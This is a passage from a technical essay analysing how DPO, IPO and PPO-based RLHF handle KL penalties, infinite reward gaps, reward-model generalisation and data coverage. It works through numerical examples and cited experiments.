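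The most common fix adds a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w)$, to the loss. Razin and colleagues show that this term adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate at which $\log\pi(y_w)$ changes. In the numerical example, at β = 0.1 and the start of training, a λ just over 0.0125 would stop the probability of $y_w$ from falling. Pal and colleagues proposed a conditional version, DPO-Positive, in 2024. Yuan and colleagues describe its loss as the same as DPO's while $y_w$ is more likely than under the reference policy, with an extra penalty once $y_w$ drops below that level.

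A supervised term did prevent the fall in refusals in the safety experiment, but it raised the refusal rate less than CHES filtering did. Keeping the probability of $y_w$ stable also doesn't prevent the rest of the distribution from changing. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised form of DPO with a supervised term. In its experiments, the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while that of dispreferred responses fell to −14.2, so almost the entire margin came from suppressing $y_l$. The model still lost capability on some tasks, even though its preferred responses were almost exactly as likely as before.

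## Do one-sided preference labels defeat the KL penalty in both methods?

The formula for the optimal policy shows when β can restrain a preference. Dividing the optimal probability of $y_l$ by that of $y_w$ cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\; e^{-\Delta r/\beta}, \qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

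A larger β keeps these odds closer to the reference policy's only if the reward gap $\Delta r$ is finite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that the gap can be infinite. If everyone prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, Bradley–Terry requires $\sigma(\Delta r) = 1$, which no finite gap satisfies. A gap of 5 gives a preference probability of 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. In the limit the gap is infinite, and the optimal policy gives $y_l$ zero probability at any β.

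The KL penalty stays finite even when the policy removes a response altogether. The smallest penalty for removing $y_l$ is $-\beta\log(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x))$, which results from sharing its probability among all other responses in proportion to their reference probabilities. For a response that the reference policy produces 30% of the time, that is 0.36β, or 3.6 units of reward even at β = 10. When the reward gap is finite, the optimum still gives $y_l$ some probability, because the penalty falls very steeply as that probability first rises from zero. An infinite gap outweighs this effect, so the optimum gives $y_l$ no probability at all.

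### One label looks like certainty

Some preferences really are unanimous. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of mathematics, where a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. Zero probability is then a reasonable target for the incorrect solution. But correct and incorrect solutions often share most of their tokens, so lowering the incorrect solution's probability without limit can make the model worse at producing the correct one.

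For most other prompts people disagree, and the labels are unanimous only because the sample is small. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair in which 80% of people prefer $y_w$. Three labels all favour $y_w$ about half the time, and ten do so about 11% of the time. When they do, the best-fitting gap is infinite, although the correct gap is 1.39. A single label always gives an infinite gap, and 20% of the time it favours the worse response, so the gap has the wrong sign.

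The reward model for PPO minimises the same $-\log\sigma(\Delta r)$ as DPO on the same pairs, so its best fit to a single label is also an infinite reward gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive both methods as cases of one general objective.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example for explicit reward models. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two. The single comparison gives an estimated gap of plus or minus infinity, and with probability 0.27 it favours the third response. In that case, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always produces the third response, whose true reward is zero. A stronger KL penalty can't correct the error because the fitted gap is infinite.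 The paper also proves that, for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem where the fully fitted reward model has an arbitrarily large error on new comparisons with probability of at least 9%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in an appendix that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, provided that the reward-model loss has a minimum. With unanimous labels it has none, because a larger reward gap between the two responses always gives a slightly lower loss. Neither method therefore has an optimum to reach on such pairs. The result of a real run depends on where it stops, and the two methods can stop in different places.

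### Repeated labels give β something to act on

Now suppose the dataset contains many labels for the same pair, and 80% of them favour $y_w$. The average DPO loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

If 80% of the labels favour $y_w$, the DPO loss has its minimum where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, so the optimal margin is $m = \ln 4/\beta$. This is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5. If the margin grows beyond this value, the labels that favour $y_l$ push it back down. An exactly fitted reward model would learn a reward gap of ln 4, and PPO's optimum with the same β would have the same margin.

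β therefore controls the result here, but an ordinary value still permits a very strong preference. At β = 0.5, the odds of $y_l$ against $y_w$ fall to one-sixteenth of their reference value. At β = 0.1, they fall to about a millionth, even though a fifth of people prefer $y_l$. The objective maximises reward, so its optimum doesn't reproduce the proportions in which people disagree. It would do so only at β = 1, and only if the reference policy found the two responses equally likely.

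With a finite gap, a strong penalty can also preserve the reference policy's ranking against the labels. Suppose the reference makes $y_l$ about 150 times as likely as $y_w$, a difference of 5 in log-probability. At β = 0.5, the 80% preference shifts this difference by 2.8 towards $y_w$, so the optimal policy still makes $y_l$ about nine times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases, because DPO's derivation assumes that the optimal policy ranks $y_w$ first. The derivation doesn't need that assumption, because its substitution into Bradley–Terry is an identity that holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. With true mixed labels, the DPO loss has its minimum at the optimal policy's log-odds. But with a single label per pair, the DPO margin has no finite target,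 so the penalty can't protect the reference policy's ranking indefinitely.

Developers can imitate mixed labels by assuming that each label is wrong with some probability ε. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists the gradient of one such variant, cDPO. That gradient is zero when $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals $1-\varepsilon$, which keeps the margin $m$ finite. But with ε = 0.1, cDPO trains every pair toward a 90% preference, whether the true figure is 55% or 99%.

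### Minima with almost no preferred responses

An unlimited margin would be less worrying if it meant that the policy produced $y_w$. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that it doesn't have to. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for every response. They show that:

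- at any β, the margin on every pair goes to infinity as the loss approaches its lowest value;
- a policy reaches that lowest value exactly when the dispreferred responses have no probability left and every preferred response has more than none.

The second condition is very weak. On a dataset of three pairs, a policy has zero DPO loss if it gives each preferred response a probability of one in a billion, each dispreferred response zero, and a string of nonsense the rest. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but can't change the end result. They also argue that this setting is closer to practice than it looks, because real datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

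The theorem describes which minima exist, but training may not reach the bad ones. If each response has its own logit, as in the earlier model without displacement, gradient descent never lowers the total probability of the preferred responses. Training can reach a bad minimum only if different responses share parameters.

Fisch and colleagues give a second model with shared parameters, in which a response is a bag of words and each word has one score. If $y_w$ is "a very good plan" and $y_l$ is "a very bad plan", the three shared words cancel, so training raises only the score of "good" and lowers only that of "bad". The most likely four-word response becomes "good good good good". The probability of "a very good plan" rises at first, but once "good" makes up about a quarter of the model's words, further training lowers it, because the losses for the other three words outweigh the gain for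 "good". For the general case, Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the probability of $y_w$ falls throughout training. The effect is strongest when the two responses are nearly identical. Real language models take word order into account, so the example illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict their output.

### β sets the speed, and training always stops

Even if β changes only how fast the margin grows, it can still change the result, because every run ends after a finite number of steps. Suppose a preference pair shares no parameters with other pairs. Once $\beta m$ is large, the weight on the pair's gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so the margin grows only with the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of the number of steps then adds about $0.69/\beta$ to the margin, which is 6.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.5. The margin has no upper limit, but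 in practice it may grow very little.

Kruzhilov turns this into a formula. Suppose training effectively stops when the gradient weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops below some threshold $\delta$, which stands for gradient noise, a falling learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting the two equal gives

$$m_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\delta} - 1\right) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2\delta.$$

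If β is less than $2\delta$, the weight is below the threshold from the start, and the policy stays at the reference. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6$\delta$ and shrinks as β increases further. With a threshold of 0.0006, close to what Kruzhilov estimated from one set of runs, the formula gives no movement at β = 0.0005 and margins of about 420 at β = 0.002, 275 at 0.01, 51 at 0.1 and 13 at 0.5.

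These figures are illustrative, since the threshold depends on the optimiser and the length of the run, but Kruzhilov's measured sweep with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same general shape. The figures explain why β seems to behave like a KL penalty in ordinary DPO runs. At the values most developers use, raising β gives a smaller margin, but this restraint comes from ending training, and a longer run would weaken it. At very small β the relationship reverses, and lowering β leaves the policy closer to the reference. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide this reversal because they rescale small gradients.

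### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the way Bradley–Terry converts probabilities into rewards. Going from a 50% to a 75% preference adds 1.1 units of reward, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and going from 99.9% to 100% adds an infinite amount. Their alternative, IPO, uses the preference probability itself as the reward. The policy maximises the chance that its response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution, minus the usual KL penalty. Because probabilities lie between zero and one, the reward gap between two responses can't exceed one.

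Consider two responses that start out equally likely, with $y_w$ always winning. Against a random draw from the pair, $y_w$ wins 75% of the time, counting a draw of the same response as half a win, and $y_l$ wins 25%. The reward gap is 0.5, so the optimal margin is $1/(2\beta)$. For a dataset of labelled pairs, IPO accordingly minimises

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO's target margin is 1 at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.1, which gives $y_w$ a probability of 73% and 99.3% respectively. Under DPO, that probability approaches 100% in both cases. If the labels are mixed and a fraction $p$ favours $y_w$, the margin that minimises IPO's loss becomes $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. For the 80% preference at β = 0.1, that margin is 3, compared with 13.9 for DPO.

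Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses, comparing each pair once and making the results consistent with a single ranking. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO's policy moved to the top-ranked response at every β they tried, while IPO's stayed closer to the uniform reference as β rose. They didn't test it on a language model.

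IPO's finite target sets the size of the margin but leaves several other problems open. The most serious is that it still constrains only the margin. The paper's appendix gives an example with three possible responses, of which the data cover two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two is a global minimum, however small their combined probability. IPO can therefore still lower the probability of $y_w$ while its loss improves, as the one-prompt displacement experiments confirmed.

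With only one label per pair, IPO also cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak one. A pair that splits people 51 to 49 has the same target as a pair on which everyone agrees, unless the training data includes more labels for that pair or the model generalises from similar pairs.

Fisch and colleagues found that adding a label consistent with a ranking can shrink the margin IPO produces between the best and worst responses. Suppose one label ranks the best of three responses above the middle one, and another ranks the middle one above the worst. IPO sets each of these margins to $1/(2\beta)$, so the best and worst responses end up $1/\beta$ apart. A third label that ranks the best above the worst gives that pair a target of $1/(2\beta)$ too, and the compromise between the three targets brings the two responses closer together. At β = 0.1, their margin falls from 10 to 6.7.

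### Why PPO may get a finite gap anyway

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest why PPO-based RLHF might overfit less than its theory implies. The reward gap that best fits a single label is infinite, but no trained reward model reaches it. In their view, practical reward models are underfitted, partly because developers regularise them, and the resulting finite gaps allow the KL penalty to have an effect. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection. They present this as an observation about practice and don't measure it.

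The way people train reward models gives this some support. Zhu and colleagues describe a known problem in which a reward model's test loss can get worse after a single epoch, so developers usually train for only one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) searched over learning rates and numbers of epochs. Their explicit reward model was most accurate on validation data after one epoch and their DPO model after two, though the differences were small. An explicit reward model also has to score all pairs with the same weights. Many similar pairs with conflicting labels can therefore act like repeated labels for one pair and keep the gap moderate.

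The reward model's design guarantees none of these things. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a simplified setting with single-token responses and fixed hidden representations. They prove that gradient descent drives the training loss of both kinds of reward model to zero, which requires the gap between preferred and dispreferred rewards to grow without limit in both. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies reward models trained on graded feedback, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses diverged to extreme values during training unless explicit regularisation kept them bounded. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to reward-model training and proves that the best fit is then finite.

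Zhu and colleagues propose a different remedy, iterative data smoothing. After each epoch, they replace the hard labels with softer ones that combine the data with the reward model's predictions. Pairs with many comparisons settle near their true preference, while a pair with only one comparison has little effect.

Even a finite reward gap gives only weak protection when β is small. Suppose a reward model stops at a gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference. At β = 0.5, PPO's optimum multiplies the reference odds of $y_l$ against $y_w$ by $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by $e^{-30}$, or about 1 in ten trillion, which no practical number of samples would distinguish from zero. The table gives this factor for this case and the others.

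| Source of the reward gap | Gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, one label | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1 in 150 |
| 80% preference, fitted exactly | 1.39 | 1 in 16 | 1 in a million |
| Underfitted reward model | 3 | 1 in 400 | 1 in ten trillion |
| One label, fitted exactly | infinite | 0 | 0 |

To get a factor of $e^{-6}$ at β = 0.1, the reward gap would have to be as small as 0.6, so the reward model would give $y_w$ a 65% chance of winning. Underfitting therefore keeps PPO's optimum well defined and dependent on β, but at a low β this optimum can be almost as one-sided as it would be with an unlimited reward gap. A PPO run may stop long before it reaches its optimum. So may a DPO run, and the stopping formula above implies that at β = 0.1 it would end with $\beta m$ at about 5, which is similar to a reward gap of 5.

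Underfitting gives an explicit reward model an advantage only if the model assigns small reward gaps to doubtful pairs and larger gaps to clear ones, and does the same for responses outside the dataset. If underfitting halved every gap, it would have the same effect as doubling β, which a developer could do without a reward model. How well each kind of reward model generalises therefore matters more than the size of its gaps.

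### Which reward model generalises better?

Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one preference dataset at a time, then compared how often each gave the preferred response the higher reward. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. DPO's implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. For example, both kinds of Gemma-2B model scored 70.8% on HH-RLHF after training on it, but on the other datasets the explicit model scored 64.1% and the DPO model 59.7%.

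There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena conversations, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the five other datasets. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of harder comparisons, against 56.3% for the explicit model.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the difference affects the trained policy. They sampled new responses from a DPO-trained Gemma-2B model, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the model trained with the explicit reward model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, and the one trained with the implicit reward model won 11.1%. Both started from 10.1%. Both were trained with DPO, so the larger gain came from the explicit reward model and not from PPO.

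Razin and colleagues looked for the cause and found that an update to an explicit reward model affects other responses according to how similar their hidden representations are, and these representations largely encode meaning. With an implicit reward, the effect also depends on the particular tokens, so an update can raise the reward of one response while lowering that of a paraphrase.

They showed this by training models to prefer four statements of agreement to four statements of disagreement. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original statements perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit rewards prefer paraphrased disagreement to paraphrased agreement.

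The results with realistic data were less extreme. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of reward model, averaged over six models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same dataset, held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
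| RewardMATH | same dataset, held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models have a clear advantage when the wording changes but the task stays the same. The advantage disappears when the task changes, and after training on UltraFeedback the implicit models were ten points ahead. Razin and colleagues don't explain that reversal. The two papers also disagree about held-out pairs from the training dataset, where Lin and colleagues found hardly any difference.

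An implicit reward model can be accurate even if its policy can't generate the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues found this when they tested a common explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which is that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognise them. Their task was to recognise a path that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model recognised 99.3% of these paths on test data, slightly more than the explicit model, but its policy didn't generate a single correct one. The result is also an example of what Fisch and colleagues proved about minima, since a large margin was compatible with almost no probability on correct answers.

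Generalisation to new wording probably matters most for PPO, because the policy keeps writing responses that no labeller has seen, often to familiar types of prompt. But accuracy in ranking pairs is an incomplete measure, since a few bad responses with very high rewards are enough to cause over-optimisation.

### Keeping the reward model and dropping PPO

Fisch and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the effect of an explicit reward model from the effect of reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the preference pairs. Then they train the policy on fixed pairs of responses, as in DPO, but replace the DPO loss with

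$$\left(\Delta r - \beta m\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the explicit reward model's gap. They call this reward distillation. Each pair now has its own finite target margin, $\Delta r/\beta$, so a doubtful pair can have a small target and a clear one a large target. If the pairs cover every possible response, the loss has the same optimum as the RLHF objective with that reward model. Real datasets don't come close to such coverage, and on a single pair the loss still restricts only the margin.

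Fisch and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a small PaLM 2 model. A separate "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later evaluated the results. It labelled the longer summary as better in 61% of the pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, so that some sets contained a misleading correlation between length and quality.

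When shorter summaries won at least half the time, every version of distillation produced higher oracle rewards than both DPO and IPO. The best version used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias, and penalised the policy for moving away from the reference. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the same penalty to DPO without a reward model did no better than distillation, which suggests that the explicit reward targets mattered.

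The ensemble's members varied in the one bias that the experiment introduced, an advantage that a developer would rarely have. The experiment also tested resistance to a misleading pattern across many pairs, which is a different problem from noise in a single label. On Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, where Fisch and colleagues added no bias, the gains were small. With a Gemini model as the judge, the ensemble version beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 64.2%. In a direct comparison, distillation from a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time. Giving the policy finite targets from an explicit reward model made little difference to quality on ordinary preference data, at least with β tuned for each method.

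## What does a penalty measured on the model's own responses add?

PPO's penalty applies to any response the policy generates, while DPO's loss applies only to the labelled pairs. The effect of this difference is easy to calculate when there are only three possible responses.

### Two policies with the same DPO loss

Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.4 to $y_w$, 0.4 to $y_l$ and 0.2 to a third response $z$ that no labeller has seen. The true rewards are 1 for $y_w$ and 0 for the other two. Policy P moves most of the probability to $y_w$, and policy Q moves nearly all of it to $z$. The table uses β = 0.1.

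| | $y_w$ | $y_l$ | $z$ | DPO loss | KL | Average reward | RL objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.49 | 1.55 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

Both P and Q make $y_w$ 100 times as likely as $y_l$, so they have the same margin, 4.6, and the same DPO loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Q is an extreme case because it has a lower loss than the reference policy but earns almost no reward.

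β determines the KL divergence only for the ideal solution. With the single labelled pair in the example, the same β and the same loss are compatible with divergences of both 0.62 and 1.55. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore describes only the ideal case when it presents DPO as solving for the best policy at a specific KL divergence.

At β = 0.1, the RL objective is 0.98 higher for P than for Q. The difference in average reward accounts for 0.89 of this and the KL penalty for 0.09. At β = 1 the penalty would contribute 0.92. So at the low values of β that developers often use, sampling from the policy helps mainly because the reward model then has to score $z$. The advantage disappears if that score is too high. The objective favors P only if the score is below about 1.09 at β = 0.1, or about 2.02 at β = 1.

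### When the reward model overrates the unlabelled response

Now let the reward model wrongly give $z$ a score of 2. The formula for the optimal policy gives the following probabilities of $y_w$.

| β | $y_w$ if $z$ scores 0 (correct) | $y_w$ if $z$ scores 2 (wrong) | $\beta\log Z$ if $z$ scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.09 |
| 1.44 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
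| 2 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| very large | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Only $y_w$ has any true reward, so its probability is also the policy's average true reward. At β = 0.1, the RL optimum under the wrong score has an even lower average true reward than Q. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also removes most of the gain that a correct score would have brought. It can't turn the wrong score into a real improvement, since no β raises the probability of $y_w$ above about 0.414.

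The last column of the table explains when $y_w$ falls. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimum gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The optimum therefore lowers a response's probability exactly when its reward is below $\beta\log Z$. This threshold is a soft average of the rewards under the reference policy. When β is large, it is close to the mean reward, exceeding it by about the variance divided by 2β. As β shrinks, it rises towards the highest reward among responses the reference can produce. The threshold also equals the maximum value of the RL objective.

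In the example, the threshold rises from 0.8 at very large β to 2 at very small β. The reward of $y_w$ is 1, between these values, so a weak penalty lowers the probability of $y_w$ and a strong one raises it, with the crossover at β = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. More generally, a response with a below-average reward loses probability at every β, and one with the highest reward gains at every β unless all rewards are equal. Any other response with an above-average reward gains under a strong penalty and loses under a weak one.

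This makes a fall in the probability of $y_w$ ambiguous. "Preferred" means only that a response beat one other response. If the pairs come from a weaker model, both responses may be worse than what the reference policy usually writes, and the correct optimum lowers the probability of both. Moving almost all the probability to $z$ at β = 0.1 is correct if $z$ deserves a score of 2 and a failure if it doesn't. A plot of the probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ during training would look the same in both cases, so someone has to evaluate $z$ to tell them apart.

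### Can training find a better response that nobody labelled?

DPO has no separate score for $z$, but it can still raise $z$ for a good reason. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The data compare only the first two responses. The third is meant to be the best, but the printed example has the two weights in the wrong order, which makes it the worst. With the order corrected, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10.

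By the threshold rule, the preferred response should lose probability however strong the penalty, because $\beta\log Z$ is above the mean reward of 5.5 at any finite β. Since the reward is linear in the features, both DPO and an explicit reward model can also infer from the labelled pair that the third response is better still, provided that their parameters are structured to reflect this linearity.

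Song and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 preference pairs covering only the first 50 responses. On-policy RL and DPO both lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses but raised it for the best response, which was not in the data. They then removed the features, so that comparing two responses gave no information about any other. With 500 responses and data on half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although nothing in the data suggested that those responses were good.

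Shared parameters can therefore cause harmful or helpful displacement. They moved probability from refusals to compliance in the safety experiment described earlier, and from mediocre responses to the best one in this simulation. The outcome depends on whether the model treats responses as similar in the ways that matter for reward.

### What each method needs from the data

In the theoretical part of the same paper, Song and colleagues study how much of the response space the data must cover. They assume that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A reward estimate that is accurate on typical reference responses may be badly wrong on rare ones. If a policy makes a rare response C times as common, the error on that response can count C times as much.

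Their results separate the two methods by which policies the data must cover:

- DPO needs global coverage, which puts a limit C on the ratio for every possible policy. The reference must then give every response a probability of at least 1/C.
- On-policy RL needs a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, as long as the reward model's scores are also bounded.

For both methods, when the relevant condition holds, the shortfall from the best possible objective is at most proportional to C times the square root of the average squared reward error. The C for nearby policies is never larger than the global C and may be far smaller. Global coverage is very demanding for language models. A nonsense string of 50 tokens might have a probability of $e^{-300}$ under the reference, which makes the global C at least $e^{300}$.

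Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, using a reference policy that never produces $z$. They start from the optimal policy and slightly lower the implicit rewards of the two covered responses. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in each implicit reward multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to $z$. The policy still fits the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite because it can produce $z$ and the reference policy can't. They prove a similar result for IPO.

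A real language model gives every string some probability, so its divergence is finite, but it can be very large. In the three-response example, no policy's KL divergence can exceed log 5, or 1.61, because the reference produces $z$ a fifth of the time. If the reference produced $z$ once in a million responses, a policy that always wrote $z$ would have a divergence of 13.8, and the DPO loss on the labelled pair would not reflect the increase.

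The RL optimum can't drift like this when rewards are bounded. The reference policy is itself an available choice and incurs no penalty, so the optimum never pays more in KL penalty than it gains in reward. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the gain is at most $2R$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

With scores between −5 and 5, this ceiling is 10 at β = 1 but 100 at β = 0.1, which is above the divergences at which two of the PPO runs described earlier broke down. Even a modest divergence does not guarantee good coverage. A policy with a KL divergence of about 5 can devote a tenth of its output to a response that it has made $e^{50}$ times as likely as before.

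The assumption of bounded scores matters as much as the penalty. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO's optimum would fail in the same way as DPO's if a reward model could give $z$ an arbitrarily high score. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during RL training. DPO has no natural equivalent, because its implicit reward for a response outside the data has no obvious limit.

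The separation is also a worst-case result. The negative result shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that gradient descent would find it. The positive result assumes that RL reaches its optimum. The separation is still stronger than the earlier example by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO chose a response that RLHF never produces, because its assumptions rule out deterministic preferences and arbitrary reward errors on the data.

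### Adding an on-policy penalty to DPO

If DPO's trouble is that its penalty doesn't reach unlabelled responses, adding one that does should help. Song and colleagues test this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, then samples two responses to each prompt from the current policy. It computes each response's log-ratio of policy to reference probability and lowers the probability of the response with the higher log-ratio relative to the other. The sampled responses need no labels or reward model. A later method in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) is also called HyPO, but it modifies the DPO loss itself and has no sampling step.

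In the example, even a small λ separates P from Q, because they have the same DPO loss but different KL divergences. The experiments used very small values of λ, such as 0.0001 for Reddit summaries, with β at 0.05. The table shows averages over three random seeds, with GPT-4 comparing each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
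| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty cut the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, and win rates rose by four to six percentage points. One plausible reason such a small λ had so much effect is that much of the drift is in directions that leave the margin unchanged, where the DPO loss doesn't counteract the penalty. When training ran for five epochs instead of one, divergence also grew less with HyPO than with DPO.

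They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general conversation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, HyPO's length-corrected win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. These runs are weaker evidence about the KL term, because HyPO also penalized response length and DPO did not.

The summarisation experiment tests the explanation fairly directly, since it keeps DPO's data and loss and adds only the penalty. But it doesn't establish that the penalty must be on-policy. Both methods used the same β, and Song and colleagues don't report a sweep over β that would show whether DPO with a larger value could match HyPO at the same divergence. They also don't report how the probability of preferred summaries changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to less displacement.

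HyPO's win rates remained below those reported for PPO in the same setting. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's explicit reward model may generalise better, which fits the difference between P and Q, where the score of $z$ mattered much more than the penalty. Sampling also removes much of DPO's speed advantage. HyPO took four to five hours to train for summarisation, compared with one to two for DPO, and 18 hours for conversation, compared with three.

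### Can an offline penalty do the same job?

Several methods try to constrain the probabilities of unlabelled responses without sampling from the current policy. One reverses the KL divergence. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the policy's responses, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over the reference policy's, so developers can estimate it from a fixed set of reference responses. It also distinguishes the two policies in the example, since it is 1.35 for P and 4.47 for Q.

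However, the two directions penalise different things. Suppose a policy produces one string half the time, where the reference produces it once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The usual penalty is then about 6.2, but the reversed one is only 0.69, because reference samples almost never contain the string. The reversed divergence mainly penalises a policy for no longer producing what the reference produces, and is much less sensitive to the new kinds of output that over-optimisation tends to produce.

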